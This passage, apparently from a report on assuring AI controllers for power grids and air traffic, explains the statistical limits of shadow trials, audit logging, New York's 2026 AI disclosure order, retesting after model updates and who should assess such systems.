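A supplier could advertise 52,416 steps without an error, although the right decision in nearly all of them was to do nothing. If the assistant handles all 52 overloads correctly, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is

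1 − 0.05^(1/52) = 5.6 per cent.

Meeting the 1 per cent criterion requires 299 overloads without a miss, which would take almost three years to observe. The trial's 4,368 hours could show only that dangerous failures occur less than about 7 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, a bound 70 times the upper limit of safety integrity level 1.

The trial is much better at measuring frequent problems than rare ones. Half a year contains 546 eight-hour shifts. If the assistant averages 1.6 false alarms per shift and they occur independently, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.5 to 1.7, below a limit of two. Shadow operation also reveals late data, missing feeds and slow computation that a simulator may not reproduce.

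A company can observe overloads faster by running the assistant in several regions, but one storm may affect all of them, and those overloads would not be independent. The company can also insert recorded or simulated faults into the assistant's data feed. The time of year matters too. For example, the 50 days of limited use before SMART's nationwide extension in the United States all fell in autumn.

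Even a very long shadow trial tests an AI controller only one decision at a time. The network follows the operators' actions, so the controller never has to deal with the accumulated results of its own. Only simulation, or letting the controller take limited action, can test that. Agreement with operators is also a weak measure, because both may be wrong, and when they disagree the controller may have found a better remedy, so testers should simulate both choices.

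### Whether the company can reconstruct a decision

Each stage depends on usable logs. The expert whom Wilden quotes doubts that most utilities could trace an AI system's decision back to its inputs. This is one person's judgment, but a company can easily check whether it applies. An auditor can pick ten past recommendations at random, including some that operators refused, and give the company a day to produce the inputs, software version, output and operator's response for each. A company that cannot do this should stay in shadow operation.

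On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Its concerns include misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year. The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings on how well the utilities' AI tools work.

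Good records can also show that an AI system did not cause a failure. On 13 November 2026, days after the announcement that SMART would go nationwide, a ground stop halted departures across the United States, and people suspected the new tool. The regulator's preliminary explanation was that excessive network traffic had destabilised telecommunications equipment (Smith, 2026, *AI Is the Punching Bag*).

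### When to test again

Evidence applies to a particular model, network and set of sensors. If the assurance case lists these beside each result, engineers can see which results a change invalidates.

| Change | Results that lapse | Minimum new test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All results for the old model | Every simulation test, with new hidden scenarios, and paired runs against the old version |
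| New line, substation or track | Proofs, replays and simulator checks for the old layout | Check of the updated simulator, then faults near the change |
| New or moved sensor | Tests with false readings; calibration of the run-time guard | Corruption of the new sensor alone and together with its neighbours |
| Supplier's model update | All results that depend on the old model | The same tests as for retraining, before the update goes live |

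The last change is the easiest to miss, because a supplier that hosts a language model on its own computers may update it without telling the customer. Contracts should require notice and let the company keep the old version until the tests are complete. The company can also run 200 recorded cases every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes 2 per cent of decisions, the chance that at least one of the 200 changes is

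1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98 per cent.

If the system is a language model that varies its answers, the company has to compare how often each answer occurs.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose software that continuously assesses a live AI system without human intervention. It can detect a change and start the tests, but a person still has to decide whether to accept any new gap. A retrained model should go through replay and shadow operation again while the old one stays in service. Near misses, drifting data and newly discovered attacks should also trigger tests, even if nobody has changed the software.

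### Who should assess the system

Developers know the system best and can easily run thousands of simulations, but they want it to pass. The network company has the operators and the records, and it suffers if the system fails, though managers who have promised savings may also want a quick release. An independent body has less at stake in the product, but it may know less about the network and can be misled if the supplier chooses which evidence it sees.

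Project Bluebird's exams combine these roles. The standard comes from training rules that Britain's aviation regulator oversees, and an assessor separate from the instructors makes the final judgment. But NATS, a partner in the project, supplies the exams, so they are not fully independent.

Independent experts do not always agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by AI controllers. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This is far better than chance and no worse for AI than for people, but it is too low to let one examiner decide a close case.

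For a grid assistant, the developer can run the large simulation tests, and the network company can run shadow operation and the operator trials. The independent body should choose the hidden scenarios, repeat a sample of the developer's tests, write the countercase and have access to the raw logs. European law does not require this arrangement. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure do the conformity assessment themselves, so a grid company that wants an outside assessor has to require one in its contract.
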